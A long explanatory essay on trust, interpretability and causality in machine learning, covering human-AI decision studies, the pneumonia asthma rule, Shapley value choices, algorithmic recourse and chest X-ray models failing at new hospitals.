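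People may also want confidence that a model serves its real purpose. Lipton gives the example of software that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone might trust the forecasts to be accurate but not trust the model to correct for racial bias in its training data or allow for its own effects. If police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of the forecasts, those officers will record more crime there. A model trained on the new records will then lead police to send even more officers, even though its forecasts could match the records throughout.

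Finally, trusting a model can mean being willing to hand over control to it. For this, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a loan officer and two models each approve or refuse the same 1,000 applications, and each makes the right decision 900 times:

| | Mistakes on the 100 applications the officer gets wrong | Mistakes on the 900 applications the officer gets right | Accuracy |
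|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 90% |

The lender loses nothing by letting model A decide, because the officer would have made the same mistakes. Model B also makes 100 mistakes, but an officer who knew when to overrule it could have prevented all of them. By Lipton's standard, the lender should therefore trust model A with control, although model B would be far more useful as the officer's assistant.

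It is hard for the officer to know when to overrule model B. Their decisions differ on 200 applications, and each is correct on 100 of them. If the officer tossed a coin to settle these cases, there would still be about 100 mistakes. Explanations might help the officer do better than chance. Model A's decisions always match the officer's, so nothing would prompt the officer to look again or ask for an explanation.

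### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as the belief that a model will keep to some "contract", together with a willingness to accept the risk that it won't. The contract might be to predict accurately, or not to discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust.

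Whether trust in a model is warranted depends on what causes it. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and attractive interfaces, so people who trust a model because of its interface will often turn out to be right. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, then damaging the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring their trust again. The more trust changes with the quality of the model, the more of it is warranted.

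An explanation can succeed by making people distrust a bad model. This limits what we can learn from studies that only measure whether explanations increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that explanations are useful, because they might also have increased trust in bad models.

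Warranted trust doesn't require seeing inside a model. Jacovi and colleagues compare two doctors, one who supports a diagnosis with respected studies and one who has a long record of correct diagnoses. A patient can have good grounds for trusting either. A patient who relies on a regulator's approval of a medical model can also have warranted trust, but only if the regulator would have noticed if the model were worse.

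An explanation can make a poor model useful. In another of their examples, a model is right only half the time overall, but an explanation shows that it is usually right about certain kinds of cases. A lender could rely on such a model for some groups of applicants and ignore it for the rest. Separate test scores for each group would show the same thing, if someone thought to calculate them.

### Whether people can spot a model's mistakes

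In an influential early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves with snow in the background and huskies without, so it learned to label almost any snowy picture a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions. It got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that highlighted the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction. Afterwards, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

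The students' trust fell when they learned why they shouldn't trust the classifier, which is a good sign. But they all saw a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one. It also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

A larger experiment avoided the first problem by comparing the earlier classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity with a second version, trained after Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many misleading words from the messages. The original classifier did better on held-out messages (94.0 percent against 88.6) but worse on web pages about the same subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0). Anyone who relied on the usual test score would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, who weren't machine learning experts,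 usually chose the better one after comparing explanations.

Both experiments asked people to judge a whole model, and the flaws were easy to recognise because people know that snow isn't part of a wolf. A loan officer has to judge one prediction after another, and the mistakes may be much less obvious.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of task in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood, most with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight.

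People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this unusual combination, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to a level more typical of the United States, had the same result.

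In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked what was unusual about the apartment. If so, a lender could reduce the problem cheaply by having officers make their own estimates before seeing the model's, or by flagging unusual applications.

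The researchers, however, had found the model's weak point by reading its weights, so they knew to invent an apartment with too many bathrooms. Transparency can therefore help someone looking for faults in advance, even if it distracts someone using the model to price apartments.

### Better decisions or just more agreement

Explanations can improve decisions without helping anyone to tell good advice from bad. In an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They had advice from an AI that was right about exactly 75 percent of the cars, and half of them also saw its written explanations. People with explanations followed right advice more often, 74.6 percent of the time against 69.9. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time against 40.0, a difference small enough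 to be chance. Together, these changes raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points:

0.75 × (74.6 − 69.9) + 0.25 × (37.7 − 40.0) ≈ 3

Decisions improved because people followed the AI's advice more often and most of that advice was right. If the AI had been right about only a quarter of the cars, the same changes in behaviour would have made decisions about half a point worse. Even the most successful group was right only 66.9 percent of the time, but could have scored 75 percent by always agreeing with the AI.

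Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its technical data. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI's overall advice more often, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

The results of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that people need something they can check. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional language model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, meaning details that supported the answer rather than an account of how the model had reached it. Some came with links to sources:

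| What came with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both, while links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5 percent of the time with neither, 47.7 percent with explanations alone and 52.6 percent with links alone.

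The links were real and mostly relevant, and useless or fake ones might have made people trust wrong answers more. People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3 percent). Explanations can therefore help people spot mistakes, but often fail to when they are fluent.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to feel less reliant on the AI, while people who used its explanations tended to feel more reliant. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to check the evidence.

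Across many experiments, explanations add little to the help people get from AI predictions alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who had both AI predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. They outperformed people who had only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, that difference was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

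Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases. The results vary between studies, so explanations may help in some tasks even though they make little difference on average.

Many of these experiments used members of the public, but experts have trouble too. According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their decisions became much worse when the AI was wrong. Explanations often increased their trust in very good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as warranted trust requires. Sometimes, though, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

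### Whether tested reliability is enough

If explanations do so little for decisions, good tests may be all that users need. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, makes the case for medicine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What patients need from a medical model is correct answers.
2. Careful testing can establish how often a model is correct, even if nobody knows how it works.
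3. Explanations are no substitute for testing, because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong.
4. The most accurate model is often an opaque one.
5. Doctors should therefore use an opaque model if it does better in careful tests, because insisting on an explanation would cost some patients their health.

Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Rudin disputes the fourth premise, which holds for some datasets and not for others, as the earlier comparisons of accuracy showed.

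The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a more general view called computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if nobody follows every step of the calculation. Evidence that the process is reliable can include tests against known answers, a record of past successes and the judgement of experts.

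The main objection is to the second premise, because a test covers only the conditions under which it was run. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this applies only to cases drawn from the same population. Jacovi and colleagues add that the test cases need correct labels, that conditions must not change much afterwards, and that the score must measure what people care about. The classifier that scored 94 percent on messages about religion failed on web pages.

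A reliabilist can reply that the classifier needed a better test, not an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues did confirm the failure by testing the classifier on the web pages. But someone has to think of that test, and an explanation can suggest it. An engineer who sees that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" has a reason to try it on texts without message headers. This is a good argument for giving explanations to engineers before a model goes into use. London could accept this argument, because it doesn't show that a doctor needs an explanation for every patient.

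*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* objects to the conclusion instead, arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. The preference matters because a model can't help patients if doctors ignore it. Suppose a black box would prevent ten misdiagnoses a year if doctors always followed it, but they follow it only half the time, so it prevents about five. An interpretable model that would prevent seven if always followed, and that doctors follow 80 percent of the time, prevents between five and six. Experiments would need to test whether real doctors behave like this, but in the apartment studies, people followed the simple transparent model no more closely than the complicated black box.

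One compromise is to allow opaque models as long as a doctor makes the final decision. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. But the doctor is a weaker safeguard if doctors often can't tell when the model is wrong. People may also stop acting on their own doubts. In five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong.

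### The comparison with human decision-makers

Human brains are black boxes too, so demanding more transparency from a model can look like a double standard. People can give reasons for their decisions, but the reasons may be wrong.

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. The experiment resembles the tests that add hints to a language model's questions, in both design and result. But the shoppers had no good reason to report because the stockings were identical, so the experiment can't show how often a loan officer misreports the reasons for a refusal.

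Defenders of the double standard reply that people can be questioned and held responsible. A refused applicant can ask the loan officer why a neighbour with the same debts got a loan. If the officer's reasons keep changing, a manager can step in. Giving a reason also commits the officer to some extent, because it is hard to refuse one applicant over missed payments and then approve another with the same record. None of this requires the officer to know what really caused the decision.

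Nobody can discipline a model as they could a loan officer, but a court or regulator can hold the lender responsible for using it. Outsiders with access to the model can also test it in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, gave language models pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. A loan officer who received thousands of such pairs would soon notice the pattern.

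Scale is the better reason for a stricter standard. If a lender employs 500 loan officers, they won't all have the same prejudices, so an applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may do better with another. But if a single model makes every decision, any flaw in it can affect every applicant. That justifies examining the model more carefully than any one officer, through tests, explanations or both.

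## What a model's associations say about causes

Someone who examines a lender's model may find that missed payments raise the predicted risk of default. That could mean that missed payments cause the model to predict a higher risk, or that they cause people to default. People often confuse these two claims, although each requires very different evidence.

An engineer can find out what caused the model's output by editing the application and running the model again. If the predicted risk drops from 8 percent to 3 percent when the engineer changes three missed payments to none, the missed payments caused the higher prediction. But the edit doesn't change the applicant, who has the same debts and the same job and is as likely to default as before.

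*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats a person's real income and the income typed into a program that assesses borrowers as two separate variables. They are normally equal, but an engineer can change the typed figure without changing the real one. The engineer can predict what the program will do knowing only that it computes its output from what people type in, but learning what makes borrowers default would require changing real borrowers' circumstances or making assumptions about why borrowers differ.

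### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a mid-1990s hospital project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of its datasets had 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It recorded 46 features for each patient, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

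Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On another of the project's datasets, their area under the ROC curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, their lead was only about 0.02.

The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The researchers asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017)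 adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Some invented death rates show why the rule was dangerous:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 8% | 25% |
| No asthma | not in the records | 12% |

If every asthma patient in the records had intensive care and everyone else had ordinary care, the records show the 8 percent death rate for asthma patients and the 12 percent rate for the rest, but not the 25 percent rate for asthma patients under ordinary care. A model trained on these records will correctly predict 8 percent for asthma patients and 12 percent for the rest. A hospital that admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 10 percent will then send the asthma patients home. If home treatment works no better than ordinary care, at least 250 of every 1,000 asthma patients will die instead of 80. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal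 the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had intensive care too.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

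Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same 14,199 patients, with extra terms for ten pairs of features. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, and suggest deleting or redrawing the curves if further investigation confirms it.

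This is good evidence that reading a model can uncover dangerous patterns. But the asthma rule stood out because everyone knew that asthma is bad for the lungs, and a similar rule about a less familiar condition might have gone unnoticed. Reading the model also doesn't reveal the correct risk, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to get it from another source. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give asthma patients a predicted risk of at most 12 percent, less than half of the 25 percent that the hospital needs to know about.

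### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two kinds of number apart. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. For the asthma patients:

P(death | asthma) = 8%

P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)) = 25%

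The model estimates the 8 percent. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 25.

The two kinds of probability often differ because of confounding, which means that something affects both X and Y. Suppose a tenth of the pneumonia patients have asthma. Of the patients who actually received ordinary care, none of whom had asthma, 12 percent died. If the hospital gave ordinary care to everybody, the death rate would be

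P(death | do(ordinary care)) = 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.3%

Asthma is the confounder here because it affects both the care a patient gets and the patient's chance of dying. Age was the confounder in the earlier example about flu vaccination.

When researchers have recorded the confounders, which we can call Z, they can correct for them:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over all values z. The formula takes the death rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all patients, instead of its share of the patients who got treatment x. It requires Z to cover all the confounding, which the data can't confirm. It also requires some patients in every group to have had treatment x. The asthma records fail this second requirement, because no asthma patient in them had ordinary care.

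A randomised trial avoids both difficulties by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. But doctors can't ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a similar example of researchers being unable to deliberately put pregnant women under stress to measure the effect on the fetus. In such cases, researchers have to rely on observation and on assumptions about what causes what. They usually draw these assumptions as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

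### Why explaining the model doesn't fill the gap

Even a clever explanation method can't extract the causes from a model that predicts well, because different causes can produce the same records. Two worlds could have identical hospital records, in which all asthma patients received intensive care and 8 percent of them died. In the first world, 25 percent would have died under ordinary care. In the second, only 5 percent would have, because their asthma medicine protects them and intensive care exposes them to new infections.

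The same training procedure, run on the same records with the same random seed, produces the same model in both worlds. Any explanation computed from that model and those records is therefore also the same, whether it is a gradient, a set of Shapley values or a curve that a doctor can read. Yet sending asthma patients home would be deadly in one world and sensible in the other. The doctors need medical knowledge or an experiment to find out which world they are in.

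In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) study three levels of causal question, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. According to the summary in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), they proved that for almost all causal models, observational data (seeing) do not settle questions about doing or imagining. Researchers can still answer causal questions from observational data by adding assumptions, but the answers then depend on those assumptions being correct.

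More detailed hospital records have the same problem, because a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. The records therefore reflect both the patient's condition and the clinician's opinion of it. In the 2015 pneumonia model, patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney trouble. Skipping the test wouldn't make anyone healthier, but Caruana and colleagues think doctors tended not to order it for people who already looked healthy.

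*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing hospitals isn't enough to separate biology from medical practice, even though practice varies between hospitals and biology presumably doesn't. In its worked example, the illness works identically in two hospitals, but patients who look the same to the model have rates of death or another outcome that differ by 9.6 percentage points. This happens because the hospitals have different mixes of patients and the model's summary of each patient leaves out some of what affects the outcome. A matching result in every hospital wouldn't prove that the biology is the same either. Giving every patient a test can help, but Shahin and colleagues still need further conditions, such as a test that captures everything about the patient's condition that affects the outcome.

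### Which average a Shapley value should use

A long dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, also involves confusion between the model and the world. Calculating these values requires substituting something for each missing feature, and there are two main ways to choose the substitute.

Janzing and colleagues explain the difference with an example that can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of all applicants have paid late (x₁ = 1), and exactly the same people have debts in collection (x₂ = 1). The model outputs x₁, so it does not use x₂. For an applicant with both problems, the output is 1, which is ½ above average.

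A conditional average fills in the missing feature based on the known one. Anyone with debts in collection has also paid late, so learning x₂ alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each feature ¼. An interventional average fills in the missing feature from the whole population, as if someone had set the known feature by hand. Late payment then gets the full ½ and collections get 0.

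Lundberg and Lee's original theory of SHAP used conditional averages, although their software approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the theory should have used interventional averages too, because changing x₂ never changes the output. Their argument is hard to dispute as an account of the model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the website LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top ones to the average applicant's values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of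 them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because a model may rely on one gene and ignore another that nearly always accompanies it, while conditional Shapley values give credit to both.

The loan test measures only the model's output, so it was bound to favour a method that tracks the model. The gene test is more interesting, but conditional averages still don't identify causes. They assign importance to any gene that is correlated with a useful one, so they produce a good list of possible causes.

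Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly a causal reading can go wrong. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × D + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, and D is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient who ate 60 grams has a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes works out at about 66 percent. With the same reading after 100 grams, it is only about 0.3 percent, because the large breakfast explains the high glucose. An accurate model will therefore use carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, and conditional Shapley values will show them lowering the risk. Nobody should conclude that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

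Martin and Haufe correct this by calculating what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention. This calculation requires a causal graph, and it gives breakfast no importance. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses the causal relations between features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". The choice is less puzzling once people specify what they want to explain. The word "interventional" is confusing because, in the standard version, people intervene only on the model's input.

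### Advice that moves the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, and it is easy to mistake for advice. For the patient with a reading of 135, it could be "you would have been classified as healthy if you had eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate". But eating those 40 extra grams would also raise the patient's glucose by 16, to 151, and the model's estimate would return to 66 percent.

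Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) illustrate this point in *Algorithmic Recourse* with a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual changes each feature by itself, so the applicant would need either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30 percent of any extra salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings. That is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000), compared with the $25,000 raise needed under the ordinary counterfactual.

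They also compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in a German credit dataset. By their measure, advice taken directly from counterfactuals required on average 39 percent more effort than the other kind when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on the accuracy of their simple linear model of how the features affect one another.

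Even advice that accounts for such knock-on effects may not improve the applicant's ability to repay, because Karimi and colleagues look only for actions that change the decision. Lipton had already described how people can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits without spending more. Their debt becomes a smaller share of their available credit, but they are no better able to pay it back.

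In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) tested this in simulations where they knew all the causes. In one, an employer predicted programmers' skill from features such as their degree and how often they contributed code on GitHub. Both ordinary counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more contributions. Applicants who made these changes got accepted, but almost none became qualified.

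König and colleagues' own method recommends only changes to the causes of skill, such as getting a degree or more experience. These changes take more effort, but they still helped applicants when the researchers trained new models on the same data. The new models accepted nearly as many of the applicants who had followed this advice as the original model had, but were unlikely to accept people who had only polished their profiles.

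An applicant may reasonably prefer the easy way to get a job or a loan, but someone who gets a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off than if they had been refused. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a score. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains its model, and advice to open such accounts stops working.

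Acting on real causes is safer but can still fail. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) constructs a case in which rejected applicants get a degree and reapply. The degree makes them more qualified, but they tend to work less independently than earlier applicants who had one. Once they make up 20 percent of the data, an updated model rejects everyone with their combination of features. To give this kind of advice, a lender would also need to know what causes repayment, and König and colleagues admit that such knowledge is rarely available.

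### Models as a source of hypotheses

Scientists can treat a model's associations as hypotheses to test, without assuming that they are causal. A misleading association is much less dangerous when used this way than when used to make medical decisions, because scientists would waste an experiment, while doctors could send a sick patient home.

Caruana and colleagues drew several such hypotheses from the pneumonia model. Its curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86, which a logistic regression with a single weight for age could not have shown. They suggest that the first may reflect changes in people's activity and health insurance when they retire, and that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They also note that the jump at 86 may be an accident of the data, and propose training on other samples to see if it persists.

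Felix Wong and colleagues carried a search for antibiotics through to an experiment in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), which Martin and Haufe cite as an example of what people hope explanations will do for science. Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the activity of about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, they searched for the part of the molecule that accounted for the high prediction, and grouped compounds that shared such a part.

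Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the groups that the explanations had picked out, and one group also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. The networks had an advantage over the pneumonia models because their training data came from experiments. The researchers had applied every compound to the bacteria themselves, whereas doctors had chosen each patient's treatment according to how ill the patient seemed. But a piece of a molecule that accounts for a prediction might merely accompany whatever kills the bacteria. The laboratory and mouse tests showed that the compounds work, but to show that this piece is responsible, chemists would have to alter it and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged.

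## Whether a model holds up in new conditions

An association that isn't causal can still be useful for prediction, as long as it lasts. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, for example, would have lasted only until a hospital acted on it. Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. It can come from moving the model to another hospital or from the passing of time.

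A model generalises in the ordinary sense if it predicts well on held-out records from the same population as its training data. Lipton points out that people generalise much more broadly, because they can apply their skills in unfamiliar situations.

Transfer learning sounds like transferability but is a training method in which engineers take a network that has learned one task and train it further on another. Many chest X-ray networks, for instance, first learn to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

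Adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. In 2013, researchers made image networks misclassify pictures by changing them so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The same networks did well on new, unaltered pictures, so a test on randomly chosen pictures would not have exposed the weakness. Most failures in new conditions, however, happen without anyone tampering with the inputs.

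### A mark that predicts well in one hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease that half of its patients have. One of its scanners leaves a small mark in the corner of each image, and staff mostly use that scanner for patients they already think are ill. So the mark matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of the hospital's images, but in only 50 percent of images elsewhere. A shadow on the lung, which is a real sign of the disease, matches the diagnosis in 85 percent of images everywhere.

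| | Accuracy on held-out images from the same hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the mark | 95% | 50% |
| Model that follows the shadow | 85% | 85% |

A model could also use both. If the mark and the shadow err independently, a patient with the mark but no shadow has these odds of being ill at the first hospital:

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.4 to 1

The best model for this hospital therefore gives the patient a 77 percent chance of being ill. By the same arithmetic, it classifies a patient with a shadow but no mark as healthy. It follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same yes-or-no answers as a model that ignores the lungs. At another hospital, the model would still give patients with the mark but no shadow a 77 percent chance of being ill, although only 15 percent of them would be.

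Testing on more images from the first hospital would only confirm the 95 percent, because the pattern the model learned is real there, not a product of chance. Researchers call this reliance on the mark shortcut learning. Using the mark is still more accurate than using the shadow at any hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis more than 85 percent of the time.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

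In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image scored 0.861, without using any information about the lungs. Networks can easily learn to identify which hospital an image comes from. One that the researchers trained to do this was right about more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two hospitals.

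To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut had raised the network's score on held-out images and apparently lowered its score in Indiana.

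The original fall from 0.931 to 0.815 probably exaggerates how much skill the network lost in Indiana. On Mount Sinai's images alone it scored only 0.805, and on NIH's alone 0.733, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. So the 0.931 was inflated to begin with. In Indiana, the network scored at least as high as networks trained at a single hospital, which got 0.725 and 0.756. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so none of its scores are precise.)

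COVID-19 detectors showed a more extreme version of this problem. Many early ones learned from positive images collected in one place and negative images collected in another, so any difference between the collections also distinguished positive from negative images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Detectors trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives at least came from the same region, also performed well on images from that collection but badly on others. Simpler networks did no better. Janizek later told Physics World that collecting better data had mattered far more than the design of the network.

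Some newer systems hold up better. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, trained a network on X-rays from one Bangkok hospital, drawing on a collection of 874,858. It scored 0.994 there and 0.970 on images from 13 other Thai hospitals. The second score is still very good, but the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6 to 3 percent. The average share of ill patients it caught fell from 92.4 to about 82 percent. Half of the paper's authors work for the company behind the system. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, from October 2025, also found mostly small drops in six studies of other kinds of scan. For example, the score of a system for detecting prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

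A good ranking score can hide a serious failure, however. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes two networks trained on NIH images and tested at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network's average score fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi, averaged over a slightly different set of conditions, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because radiologists there had labelled the images more carefully. But the cut-offs chosen at NIH did not transfer. With them, the network caught 42.4 percent of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only one of 121 (0.8 percent) at Stanford. It still ranked patients with edema well above most others, so a new cut-off could have fixed much of the problem at Stanford, provided that someone had labelled enough local images to notice it.

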